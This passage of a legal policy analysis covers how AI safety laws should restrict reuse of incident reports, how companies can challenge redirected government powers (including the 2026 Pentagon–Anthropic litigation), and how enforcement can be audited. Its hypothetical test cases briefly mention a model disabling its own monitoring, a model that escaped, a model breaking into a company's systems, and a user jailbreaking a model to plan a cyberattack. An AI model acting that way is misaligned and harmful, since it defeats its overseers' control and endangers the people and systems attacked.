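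A company that does not report loses much of this protection. CISA can issue a subpoena if it believes a company has failed to report. If the company's answers suggest a violation or a crime, CISA can pass them to a regulator or to the Justice Department. A state AI law could copy this difference in treatment, which rewards companies for reporting on time.

Nobody yet has good evidence that the act's protections make companies more candid, because companies don't have to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026.

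### Candour and impunity

A developer might want such protection because reporting an incident could cost it more than staying silent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company discovers an incident it might have to report. If it files a report, there is a 20% chance that another agency will use the report in a case that costs the company $20 million, for an expected cost of $4 million. If it stays silent, there is a 50% chance that the state will find out and impose SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, for an expected cost of $500,000.

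Staying silent is therefore much cheaper than reporting. If a use restriction reduced the chance of a second case to 2%, reporting would cost $400,000 and become the cheaper choice. A legislature could instead raise the penalty for silence, but the penalty would have to exceed $8 million to have the same effect. Companies also care about their reputations, and many of their staff care about safety, so the real decision doesn't depend only on these costs, though a reporting system depends more on trust when the penalty is smaller.

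Aviation has relied on that trust since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System but doesn't regulate airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration does regulate them, but its own rule bars it from using those reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. The rule doesn't cover accidents or crimes. That exclusion matters because a reporting system that protected criminals would soon lose public support.

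Restricting the reuse of safety reports can shield wrongdoing. A company that expected a lawsuit over its chatbot could put every damaging fact into a safety report and then argue that those facts could not be used against it. Victims might also find that the state had known about a defect for a year without telling anyone. A restriction should therefore cover the report, not the conduct it describes. Whether officials may act on suspicions raised by a report is harder to settle.

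The EU's highest court ruled on this question in a 1992 case about Spanish banks. It held that national authorities couldn't use information from the Commission's antitrust files as evidence in their own cases. But they didn't have to suffer "acute amnesia", so they could open an investigation based on what they had read and gather fresh evidence. This compromise lets officials pursue serious misconduct, but it would do little to reassure an AI developer, because a consumer lawyer who had read the incident report would know exactly which documents to ask for.

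AI laws should go further than the EU court and restrict the use of information as leads as well as evidence. A state has only a few frontier developers to watch, and it will learn about near misses mostly from what those developers choose to put in writing. This restriction will leave some misconduct unpunished for longer.

### A model use restriction

The following wording would apply to incident reports, summaries of internal risks, audit reports and employees' reports:

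1. Officials may use a safety report, and anything they learn only because of it, to prevent, investigate or respond to a catastrophic risk or to enforce this act.
2. They may also use it to prevent a death or serious injury that is likely to happen soon, including by warning the people or companies in danger.
3. A judge may let prosecutors use it against a crime with a maximum sentence of at least five years, if they cannot reasonably get the evidence another way. The company must have a chance to object, unless that would endanger the investigation.
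4. Officials may use it for no other purpose, whatever any other state law allows.
5. Anyone who receives the report must accept these limits in writing. The sender must record who received it, when and why.
6. These limits do not protect facts that officials learn from another source, and they give nobody immunity for the conduct a report describes.
7. The state must delete each report after ten years, unless an open case needs it.

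Under the first rule, the tax agency that received a developer's figures on computing equipment could not use them for an audit. It could still ask the developer for the same figures under its own powers, provided that the report didn't prompt the request.

The second rule fills a gap in the current laws. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, the victim needs a warning more than the governor does, but California's sharing clause lists only public bodies. It therefore doesn't clearly allow the Office of Emergency Services to tell a private company that a model has broken into its systems.

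The third rule is the easiest to abuse, because federal and state fraud laws are so broad that a determined prosecutor can often describe a disfavoured company's conduct as a serious crime. Singapore's closed list of crimes is narrower. The judge, the company's right to object and the requirement to look elsewhere first should stop the weakest requests, though probably not all of them.

Deleting reports after ten years would also remove records that researchers might want for studying how AI failures have changed, so the office should keep anonymous summaries.

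### Three reports that test the rule

Suppose a developer reports that a user has tricked its model into helping to plan a cyberattack on a city's water-treatment plant, apparently for the coming weekend. Under the second rule, officials can warn the police, the FBI and the plant's operator immediately, without asking a judge or deciding whether the attack would kill more than 50 people. If it could kill that many, the first rule also lets them investigate the user. Otherwise, prosecutors can apply to a judge under the third rule once the danger has passed.

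The second rule covers only what is needed to prevent a particular death or injury that is likely to happen soon, so an official couldn't stretch it by claiming that a chatbot's advice endangers teenagers in general. Officials could use a report to contact a suicidal teenager's family, but the attorney general's consumer team couldn't use it to build a lawsuit.

Suppose a company files a report on March 3 saying that one of its models has disabled its own monitoring, then commits securities fraud on March 10 by telling investors that it has had no serious safety problems. If that statement was materially misleading about catastrophic risk, it also violates SB 53. The attorney general can then use the report to seek a penalty of up to $1 million, though the investors may have lost a thousand times as much.

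The attorney general can't simply send the report to a securities regulator for a civil case. Criminal prosecutors could ask a judge for it, since securities fraud usually carries a long maximum sentence. The company would object that prosecutors can subpoena its records instead. The judge should reject that objection if nobody outside the safety office had any reason to look for those records.

A civil regulator may therefore learn of the fraud late or not at all, which is a loss for investors. An exception for every financial violation would be worse, because lawyers would edit incident reports with shareholders in mind and safety officials would learn less from them. An employee who knows about the fraud can still report it directly to the securities regulator, which can then demand the company's records.

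**An employee's immigration status.** An incident report names the engineer who first noticed that a model had escaped and mentions that her work visa has expired. Her status is unrelated to any catastrophic risk, endangers nobody and is not a crime with a five-year sentence, so the rule forbids officials to use the report against her or pass it to immigration authorities. Without that protection, foreign engineers would have a strong reason not to report what they saw.

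A state's rule here may conflict with federal law. A 1996 statute bars states from restricting what their officials tell federal immigration authorities about a person's citizenship or immigration status, and judges have disagreed about whether the statute is constitutional. State law also can't control what a federal agency does with a report once the agency has a copy, or reliably block a federal subpoena for the state's own files. Only Congress could bind federal agencies, for example by amending the FRONTIER Act to restrict how they use the reports.

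The safest way to protect the engineer is to leave her personal details out of the report. California requires four items in an incident report, and none of them is a name or a nationality. The state should use its reporting form to instruct companies to identify staff by role. Before storing or sharing a report, the office should delete any personal details it contains. Officials who need to interview the engineer can ask the company to put them in touch.

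## Challenging a redirected power in court

A company that believes an official has redirected a power can ask a judge to stop the official. In the United States, lawyers usually start with claims that don't depend on the official's motive, because motives are hard to prove. The table lists the main grounds in the order a lawyer would normally try them.

| Ground | What the company must prove | Main evidence | Usual relief |
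|---|---|---|---|
| No statutory authority | The statute doesn't permit the act, whatever the reason for it | The statute's text and history | The court sets the act aside |
| Arbitrary decision | The official ignored something important, weighed something Congress ruled out, or gave a reason that the evidence contradicts | The agency's own record of the decision | The court sets the decision aside or returns it to the agency |
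| Pretext | The stated reason is not the real one | The same record, plus emails and testimony if the judge allows them | The agency must decide again and give its real reason |
| Retaliation for speech | Protected speech was a substantial motive for an act that would deter an ordinary person from speaking | Officials' statements, timing, treatment of similar companies | An order forbidding the act |
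| Denial of due process | The government took away a protected interest without fair notice and a chance to reply | What officials told the company, and when | A hearing, and sometimes nothing more |

The first three usually rest on the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside unlawful acts of federal agencies. It doesn't cover the president or state officials. The last two rest on the Constitution, so they apply to state officials too.

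### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

All five grounds came up in 2026 when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. US defence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

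On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

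Hegseth then signed formal designations under two procurement laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713. Section 3252 began as a 2010 measure against sabotage of military computer systems. Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and challenges to designations under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic sued there and in California on March 9.

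The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic not to tamper with a future version of Claude. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier creates a real operational risk if it keeps control over lawful military uses of essential software. Commanders do need to know in advance what a tool won't do. The courts had to decide whether the two statutes covered that risk, and whether it was the government's real reason for using them.

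### No statutory authority

Arguing that an official lacks legal authority is attractive because the challenger doesn't have to prove bad faith. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on February 20, 2026, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't let the president impose tariffs. The act lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency, and Trump had used it to tax goods from nearly every trading partner. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court distinguished regulating imports from taxing them, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. The challengers didn't have to show that the emergencies were a sham.

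By the time the challengers won, the government had already collected more than $130 billion, and it imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours of the ruling, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The replacement law, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, caps tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling therefore pushed the president towards a power with tighter limits, which is a gain even though importers kept paying tariffs.

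The Court agreed with Learning Resources, the toy company that gave the case its name, but ordered its suit dismissed for lack of jurisdiction because tariff cases belong in a specialist trade court. The ruling took effect through a companion case brought by other importers. A safety statute can keep companies from suing in the wrong court by naming the court that hears challenges.

In Anthropic's litigation, the question of authority depended on how Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk. The definition is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it. Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on August 27 that this covers covert attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She thought the Pentagon's reading could make any stubborn or inquisitive supplier a potential adversary of the United States.

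Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and its list of acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under that section by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other statute.

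Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and warned that the majority would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions officials dislike. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay. That company could "deny" the government access, which the statute also treats as a risk.

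Henderson's reading seems better, because a definition that covers nearly every software supplier hardly limits the official who applies it. The Supreme Court was also wary of very broad readings in *Bond* and *Van Buren*. If section 4713 had used the word "adversary," that would probably have settled the matter in Washington, as it did in California.

The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. Its lawyers asked Judge Lin to assume that he couldn't have meant what he posted, since he had no power to order it. She refused, because that reasoning would let officials escape review by going far enough beyond their powers.

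### Arbitrary decisions

An official who has authority must still use it reasonably. Judges look for a sensible link between the evidence and the decision, whether or not they would have made the same choice. They normally consider only the documents the agency had when it decided.

The record in the California case contained little support for the Pentagon's decision. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available and to explain to Congress which ones it considered. Hegseth stated that none were reasonably available, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any alternatives. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, provided it instead.

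Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The company gave evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government dropped the argument. Lin set the designation aside.

The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving on similar facts. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might build unwanted limits into later models, and it accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of each use of Claude. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the majority treated missed procedural steps as harmless because following them wouldn't have changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning favours officials who decide before looking at the evidence, since no procedure would change their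 minds.

Even a company that wins on this ground may only delay the outcome. Courts often send the decision back to the agency, which can then reach the same result with a fuller explanation.

### Pretext

The leading case on pretext is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the 2020 census should ask whether people were citizens because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it.

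The Supreme Court accepted that Ross had the authority to ask about citizenship and that the evidence before him could support his choice. But five justices found the stated reason contrived. They sent the matter back to the department, and the administration dropped the question because it had to print the forms.

The ruling does not bar an official from having unstated reasons, including political ones, alongside an honest stated one. A judge will normally let a company search beyond the official record only after a strong showing that the official acted in bad faith, and the company may need emails from outside that record to make that showing.

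Anthropic had unusually good evidence. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, but Michael did not write the memo justifying it until Monday, and Hegseth signed it on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to see why he would want a contract with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat to national security. Michael's account of the danger also changed. On March 17 he told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he mentioned only the risk from updates.

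Lin found that the Pentagon's reasons appeared pretextual. An official who took more time might have avoided that finding. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted a decision that an agency had spent six weeks reconsidering, even though officials had made their preference clear from the start.

### Retaliation for speech

A retaliation claim lets a company challenge an act that would otherwise be lawful. Once the company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the act, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

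Lin found that the government couldn't prove this. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown. Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. The same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high security clearance and raised no supply-chain concern.

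The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and suffered harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two. It attributed the designation to the failed negotiations. The Pentagon had tolerated years of public advocacy from Anthropic and continued to seek its business. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the court's conclusion can't be reconciled with the California findings.

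Both courts had supporting evidence. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract terms, which supports the D.C. Circuit. But Anthropic's disagreement with the Pentagon had been in the news for weeks by then, and the memo contains an explicit complaint about the publicity. Officials were most likely angry about both the refusal and the criticism.

If so, the breadth of each measure matters. Concern about military software can't explain why a contractor had to stop using Claude in work unrelated to the military, so Lin's ruling is persuasive on the wider bans. The order before the D.C. Circuit covered only defence work, and the contract dispute could explain it without any wish to punish speech.

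The usual remedy is an order that forbids the retaliation but doesn't require the government to buy from the company that sued. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### Due process

The Constitution requires a fair procedure before the government takes away a protected interest, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. Reputation alone isn't a protected interest, so a company must usually show that the government damaged its reputation and also took away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts.

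Lin held that Anthropic had lost both without any chance to answer Michael's memo, which it first saw during the lawsuit. She found no urgency, and a warning to the company could have cleared up the mistake about its access to installed models. The D.C. Circuit thought a chance to reply afterwards was enough, because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months weakens that argument.

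A company that proves only a procedural failure may remain under the restriction. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labelling it a "Chinese military company", but left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered.

### Where the Anthropic cases stand

The permanent injunction in California blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider bans. The other designation remains in force, and on its own it still allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

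The courts also differed on protecting Anthropic while the cases continued. Lin suspended the government's actions 17 days after the company sued. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to do the same, although it thought Anthropic was likely to "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

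Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November the court hadn't announced a decision.

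### Powers that escape review

Export controls are much harder to challenge than either procurement law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts what officials do under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review, so a company can't bring an ordinary claim that an export control is arbitrary or pretextual. It can still bring constitutional claims, or argue that officials acted entirely outside their powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared that last argument to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

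In 2020 the Commerce Department put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist over forced labour in Xinjiang. The company challenged the listing in court, arguing that Congress hadn't authorised the department to use the list against human-rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because the company hadn't shown the sort of extreme and obvious error that this claim requires. The department's aim was admirable, but the same standard would also protect an official who redirected a power for a worse purpose.

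Anthropic would also have had to show an obvious error if it had sued over the June 2026 export-control letter. The lawyers who doubted that Commerce could control remote access had a reasonable argument, but that may not have been enough.

Judges also hesitate to second-guess officials on national security, and they may read secret evidence that the company never sees. The California case was unusual because the government filed its entire record in public. If a similar memo had relied on classified intelligence, Anthropic couldn't have rebutted it point by point.

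Many disputes never reach a judge because the company needs the regulator's goodwill. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, but its dispute with Commerce ended after 18 days with promises about future models. Verizon had even less reason to sue, since it got its merger approved.

Informal pressure is also hard to challenge, because a court usually needs a definite act to review. Hegseth's social media post counted as one because he wrote that it was final and "effective immediately." A phone call suggesting that a company "think about its relationship with Washington" wouldn't qualify. The company could still bring a First Amendment claim like the NRA's against Vullo if it could prove a threat aimed at speech.

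Its users would struggle to bring that claim themselves. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media users couldn't sue federal officials over removed posts because they hadn't shown that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them further harm.

Favouritism is also hard to challenge in court. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), federal courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If an official ignores a favoured company's violation, the company's competitors usually have no case. Congress can overcome that presumption by specifying in the law when the agency must act.

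State safety laws work differently. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty, so a judge examines the alleged violation if the company contests it. The judge is much less likely to examine the choice to investigate that company, which is where a redirected power would probably do harm.

### Improper purpose in Britain and the European Union

British courts ask directly whether an official used a power for the purpose Parliament intended. In *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968), dairy farmers in south-east England wanted the minister to send their complaint about milk prices to an investigating committee. The law allowed him to do so but didn't require it. He refused, partly because he would be expected to act if the committee agreed with the farmers.

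The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that the minister could use his discretion only to promote the policy and objects of the act. It also said that if all the evidence supports one decision and a minister makes the opposite one without giving a reason, judges may infer that he has no good reason. The minister then referred the complaint to the committee, which sided with the farmers. He rejected its advice, which shows that a claimant can win in court on improper purpose and still not get the decision they wanted.

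*Congreve v Home Office* (1976) is closer to a traded threat of enforcement. When the price of a colour television licence was about to rise from £12 to £18, thousands of people renewed early at the old price. The Home Office threatened to revoke their licences unless they paid the extra £6. The statute gave it a power to revoke licences, with no express limit. The Court of Appeal held the threat unlawful because the Home Office was using that power to collect money Parliament hadn't authorised it to collect.

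The British doctrine, unlike the First Amendment, also covers threats unrelated to speech. If an official had several purposes, British courts generally ask whether the improper one materially influenced the decision.

European Union law has a similar rule with a much harder test. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU's courts annul an act for "misuse of powers". The claimant needs objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the institution's only or main purpose was to achieve something other than its stated aim, or to evade a procedure set by the treaties.

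Claims on this ground rarely succeed. One succeeded in *Giuffrida v Council* (1976), where the Council, an EU institution, had held a recruitment competition solely to give a particular official the job and practically admitted it. A claim usually fails if the institution also had a legitimate reason, so companies tend to argue instead that a decision was disproportionate or badly reasoned.

### One fine under three legal systems

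Suppose a regulator fines a developer 1 million in local currency for reporting a serious incident six days late. The report was late, and the statute allows the fine. But the developer's chief executive had endorsed the opposition three weeks earlier, two competitors had received only warnings for longer delays, and the regulator's staff had recommended a warning in this case. A political adviser had also emailed the regulator, asking it to "find something" on the company. Britain has no comparable AI law, so assume it has copied the American one.

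If a US federal agency imposed the fine and the Administrative Procedure Act applies, the challenge to the agency's authority fails, because the statute lists late reporting as a violation. The claim that the decision was arbitrary is stronger, because the agency treated similar companies differently without explaining why. If the company wins only on that ground, the agency may get another chance to explain.

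To prove pretext, the company needs the adviser's email, which the agency may have left out of its official record. A judge might allow a search for it because of the warnings to competitors. The email would be strong evidence of pretext, though the agency could reply that it also cared about late reports.

Retaliation is probably the company's best claim. The endorsement is protected speech, and the agency would have to prove that it would have fined the company against its own staff's advice even without the endorsement. But people who allege a retaliatory arrest must usually show that the police had no good grounds for it, and in 2019 one federal appeals court applied a similar rule to a town's civil lawsuit. A judge who extended that rule to fines could reject the claim because the report was late. The rule for arrests has an exception when the police leave others alone for the same conduct,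 so the claim could still succeed because of the two warnings. If the company wins, the court can cancel the fine.

The British court would start with the adviser's email, which the regulator would have to disclose because public bodies have a duty to be candid with the court about how they made a decision. The company would have to show that the political motive materially influenced the fine. It could rely on the staff recommendation and the warnings, and it would probably succeed. Under a 2015 reform, judges must refuse a remedy if the result would very likely have been much the same without the error. That rule shouldn't protect the regulator here, because without the adviser the company would probably have received a warning instead of a fine.

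An EU company would have the most trouble. The late report gives the Commission a real ground for a fine, and a single email may not prove that the Commission's main purpose was political. Evidence that competitors received only warnings would help less than it would elsewhere, because EU courts have often held that a company can't escape a fine just because the Commission spared others. Since the Court of Justice can reduce the fine, it would most likely set a smaller one for the brief delay and make no finding about the political motive.

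Without the email and the staff recommendation, all three cases would be much weaker. The company would have only the timing and the two warnings, and it might not know about the warnings unless the regulator had published them.

### What makes a claim winnable

A closed list of grounds for using a power helps most, because a company can then win by showing that the government exceeded its authority, without proving a motive. The tariff ruling depended on what the statute left out, and the word "adversary" made one of Anthropic's two cases much easier. Every ground should describe a danger, and none should end with a phrase as open-ended as "or otherwise manipulate".

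Written reasons help because officials often reveal more than they intend. Michael's complaint about the press became some of the best evidence against the Pentagon. Reasons written after the decision are much less useful, so a statute should require written reasons before an order takes effect. An emergency might justify delaying the full version by a day or so, if the official records the essential reason at the time.

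The law also needs to say what happens when an official fails to give reasons. The 2018 procurement law requires written findings too, but the D.C. Circuit accepted brief ones. A legislature could write: "A court must set aside an order if the official did not consider a less restrictive measure and explain in writing why it was inadequate." This rule could force a judge to lift an order restricting a dangerous model because of a paperwork error. An exception could keep the order in force for up to seven days while the official corrects the error, if the government shows that lifting it would create a catastrophic risk.

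The record has to include messages from outside the agency, since political pressure usually comes from outside. It also has to survive until someone sues. On November 23, 2026, a federal judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve emails, texts and drafts from Project Meridian, an advisory panel on military technology. Watchdog groups had sued over the panel's secrecy three weeks earlier. The Pentagon had argued that its promises to keep the records were enough, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The judge wasn't sure that those promises protected documents held by the contractor running the project.

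An AI safety law could impose that duty from the day officials open a case and extend it to contractors and personal phones. Officials who know this may talk in person instead, so the law should also require the official who signs an order to list, under penalty of perjury, everyone outside the agency who asked for it.

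## Monitoring enforcement and changing the law's scope openly

Officials may use a power for something the law was not meant to cover, and most such cases never reach a judge because companies settle or keep quiet. Someone outside the enforcing office therefore has to check its files periodically to see what officials are using the power for. Officials also need a lawful way to widen the act when a new danger appears, or they will be tempted to stretch its existing wording.

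### What to record

The enforcer should keep a single register with an entry for every investigation, formal demand, lawsuit and settlement under the act. Staff should fill in most of each entry on the day they open the matter, since people find it easy to invent good reasons later. An entry needs:

- the listed danger or the duty that the action concerns
- the evidence officials had when they began
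- everyone outside the enforcement team who asked for the action, including the governor's staff, donors and rival companies
- other developers that did much the same thing, and why officials left them alone
- the outcome, with every term of a settlement or the reason for closing the file

The fourth item takes the most work, but without it an outsider can't tell strict enforcement from selective enforcement. An office that handles a dozen matters a year could probably complete the whole register in a few days of staff time. In an emergency, officials could act first and write the entry within 48 hours.

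An official who misuses a power won't record the real reason, but a false entry gives an auditor something to disprove and gives a junior lawyer who knows it is false something specific to report.

### Who should read the register

A legislative committee should see every entry in the register, including confidential ones, because only the legislature can correct the law. But the committee's majority may belong to the enforcer's party and may like what the enforcer is doing. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act offers a useful precedent. It requires the office it creates to send a yearly safety report to the minority leaders of both chambers and the senior minority members of two committees, as well as to the majority. The register should go to the same people, since the minority party has the most reason to complain.

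Auditors have more time to read files than legislators do. California's State Auditor is independent of the governor and the attorney general and can demand state agencies' records. The federal Commerce Department has an inspector general, but the president can dismiss inspectors general and removed more than a dozen in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, so it is a safer choice for reviewing a power that the president's appointees hold.

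A judge hearing a contested case should be able to see the entries on comparable companies, which the developer might otherwise never learn about.

The public should see less at first, because news of an investigation can damage a company that has done nothing wrong. The enforcer could publish the number of open matters each year and release the full entry for a matter only when it ends in a penalty or settlement.

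### What the laws already require

None of the American laws requires a register like this. They mostly require officials to report on developers, which does little to help an overseer check the officials' own conduct.

| Law | Reports already required | Main gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yearly reports on incidents and employees' reports, from January 2027 | Investigations, lawsuits and settlements | California Legislature |
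| New York RAISE Act | Yearly report on incidents and recommended changes to the law, from January 2028 | Investigations, lawsuits and settlements | New York State Senate |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports on emergency orders at least twice a year; yearly GAO report on the market for outside verifiers | Ordinary penalty cases | Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |
| EU AI Act | Review of the whole Act, including how the EU organises enforcement, by August 2029 and every four years after | Individual cases | Article 112 of the Act |

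California's two yearly reports must contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information. This protects companies, but it removes the details an overseer would need to compare those companies. There are so few frontier developers that journalists may still be able to work out who was involved from a report of two incidents in a year.

The FRONTIER Act is much better on emergency orders. The bill text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan requires the regular report to Congress to include the outcome of every hearing and lawsuit over an order, and any change in the government's methods for assessing risk. Congress could improve the bill with little extra work by having GAO review penalty cases in the yearly report it must already write about verifiers.

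### An audit of 40 actions

Suppose a state with a law like SB 53 has eight frontier developers, and its attorney general takes 40 actions in three years. An auditor sorts the actions by the subject recorded for each in the register. The numbers are invented.

| Subject | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A danger on the statute's list | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Late, missing or misleading documents | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
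| Anything else | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| All actions | 12 | 13 | 15 | 40 |

Only 12 of the 40 actions, or 30%, concern a listed danger. But the 20 paperwork cases enforce duties that the legislature created to give early warning of catastrophes, so it would be wrong to count the other 70% as unrelated to them. Under SB 53, every violation that carries a penalty involves a document, a statement, an incident report or the company's own framework. In a year when no model does anything alarming, an honest enforcer might bring only paperwork cases.

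The attorney general can still use paperwork violations as a pretext for pursuing a company, because every large company eventually files something late. The auditor therefore needs to look at which companies the attorney general chose to pursue.

Nine of the paperwork cases concern late incident reports. The register lists 20 late reports from the eight developers. One company, whose chief executive has criticised the attorney general, filed five of them and faced action over four, or 80%. The other seven companies filed 15 and faced action over five, or 33%.

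That could be chance, even though it looks like retaliation. If the attorney general had picked nine of the 20 late reports at random, the critic's company would have had at least four of its five picked about 10% of the time. If each of the eight companies had an independent 10% chance of seeming singled out, the chance that at least one did would be 57%. The auditor can reduce this problem by listing the attorney general's public critics before looking at the data.

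The growth in the "anything else" row, from 8% of actions in the first year to 33% in the third, is no more conclusive. Those two years had 27 actions in total, six of them in this row. If those six had fallen at random among the 27, the first year would have had one or none about 14% of the time.

More data would help, but it would arrive too late. If the same pattern of late reports continued for another three years, the 10% would fall to about 1%, but by then the state might have a new attorney general. Even a strong statistical result wouldn't show why the critic was treated differently, since the critic's reports may have been later than the others or concerned more serious incidents.

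One advantage of the small numbers is that the auditor can read every file. At two days a file, 40 files take 80 working days, or about four months.

Suppose the auditor does this and starts with the eight actions in the last row. Staff entered two under the wrong heading, since both concern the suspected theft of a model. Staff passed two complaints about teenagers to the consumer team within days, and closed a complaint about a chatbot's politics without contacting the company. The other three are cases of redirected powers. In one, officials used a safety demand to collect evidence for a consumer lawsuit. In another, they pressed a company to change its chatbot's answers about a tax proposal, and in the third, they asked a company to move a planned data centre.

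Two of the critic's four late reports concerned incidents the company had concealed, which justified a penalty. In the other two cases, staff had recommended a warning, but the attorney general overruled them after a call from the manager of the attorney general's re-election campaign.

Officials also used their power for another purpose in one of the 12 cases about a listed danger. The file cites biological weapons, but its only evidence is a newspaper column, and officials closed the case on the day the company stopped funding a ballot measure.

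The auditor therefore finds six redirected powers among the 40 actions, or 15%. Three of the six had respectable labels in the register, so an auditor who read only the suspicious-looking files would have missed those three. An auditor who counted every action in the last row as drift would have wrongly accused the office five times.

An audit also has to cover matters that officials never opened. If Biber is right that agencies neglect goals that are hard to measure, an office could drift by leaving incident reports unread while it spends its time on more visible work. The auditor should check that somebody followed up on each serious report.

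### The chemical-security lapse

Legislators who would rather not depend on auditors can add a sunset clause, which makes a power expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Officials then have to justify how they have used the power. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no such clause. The main American example of a sunset clause in a catastrophe-prevention law is discouraging.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme began in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or releasing them from plants. It was run by CISA, the federal agency that will also collect cyber-incident reports. By 2023, CISA had designated about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026). Those facilities had to meet 18 security standards on matters such as fences, cybersecurity and background checks.

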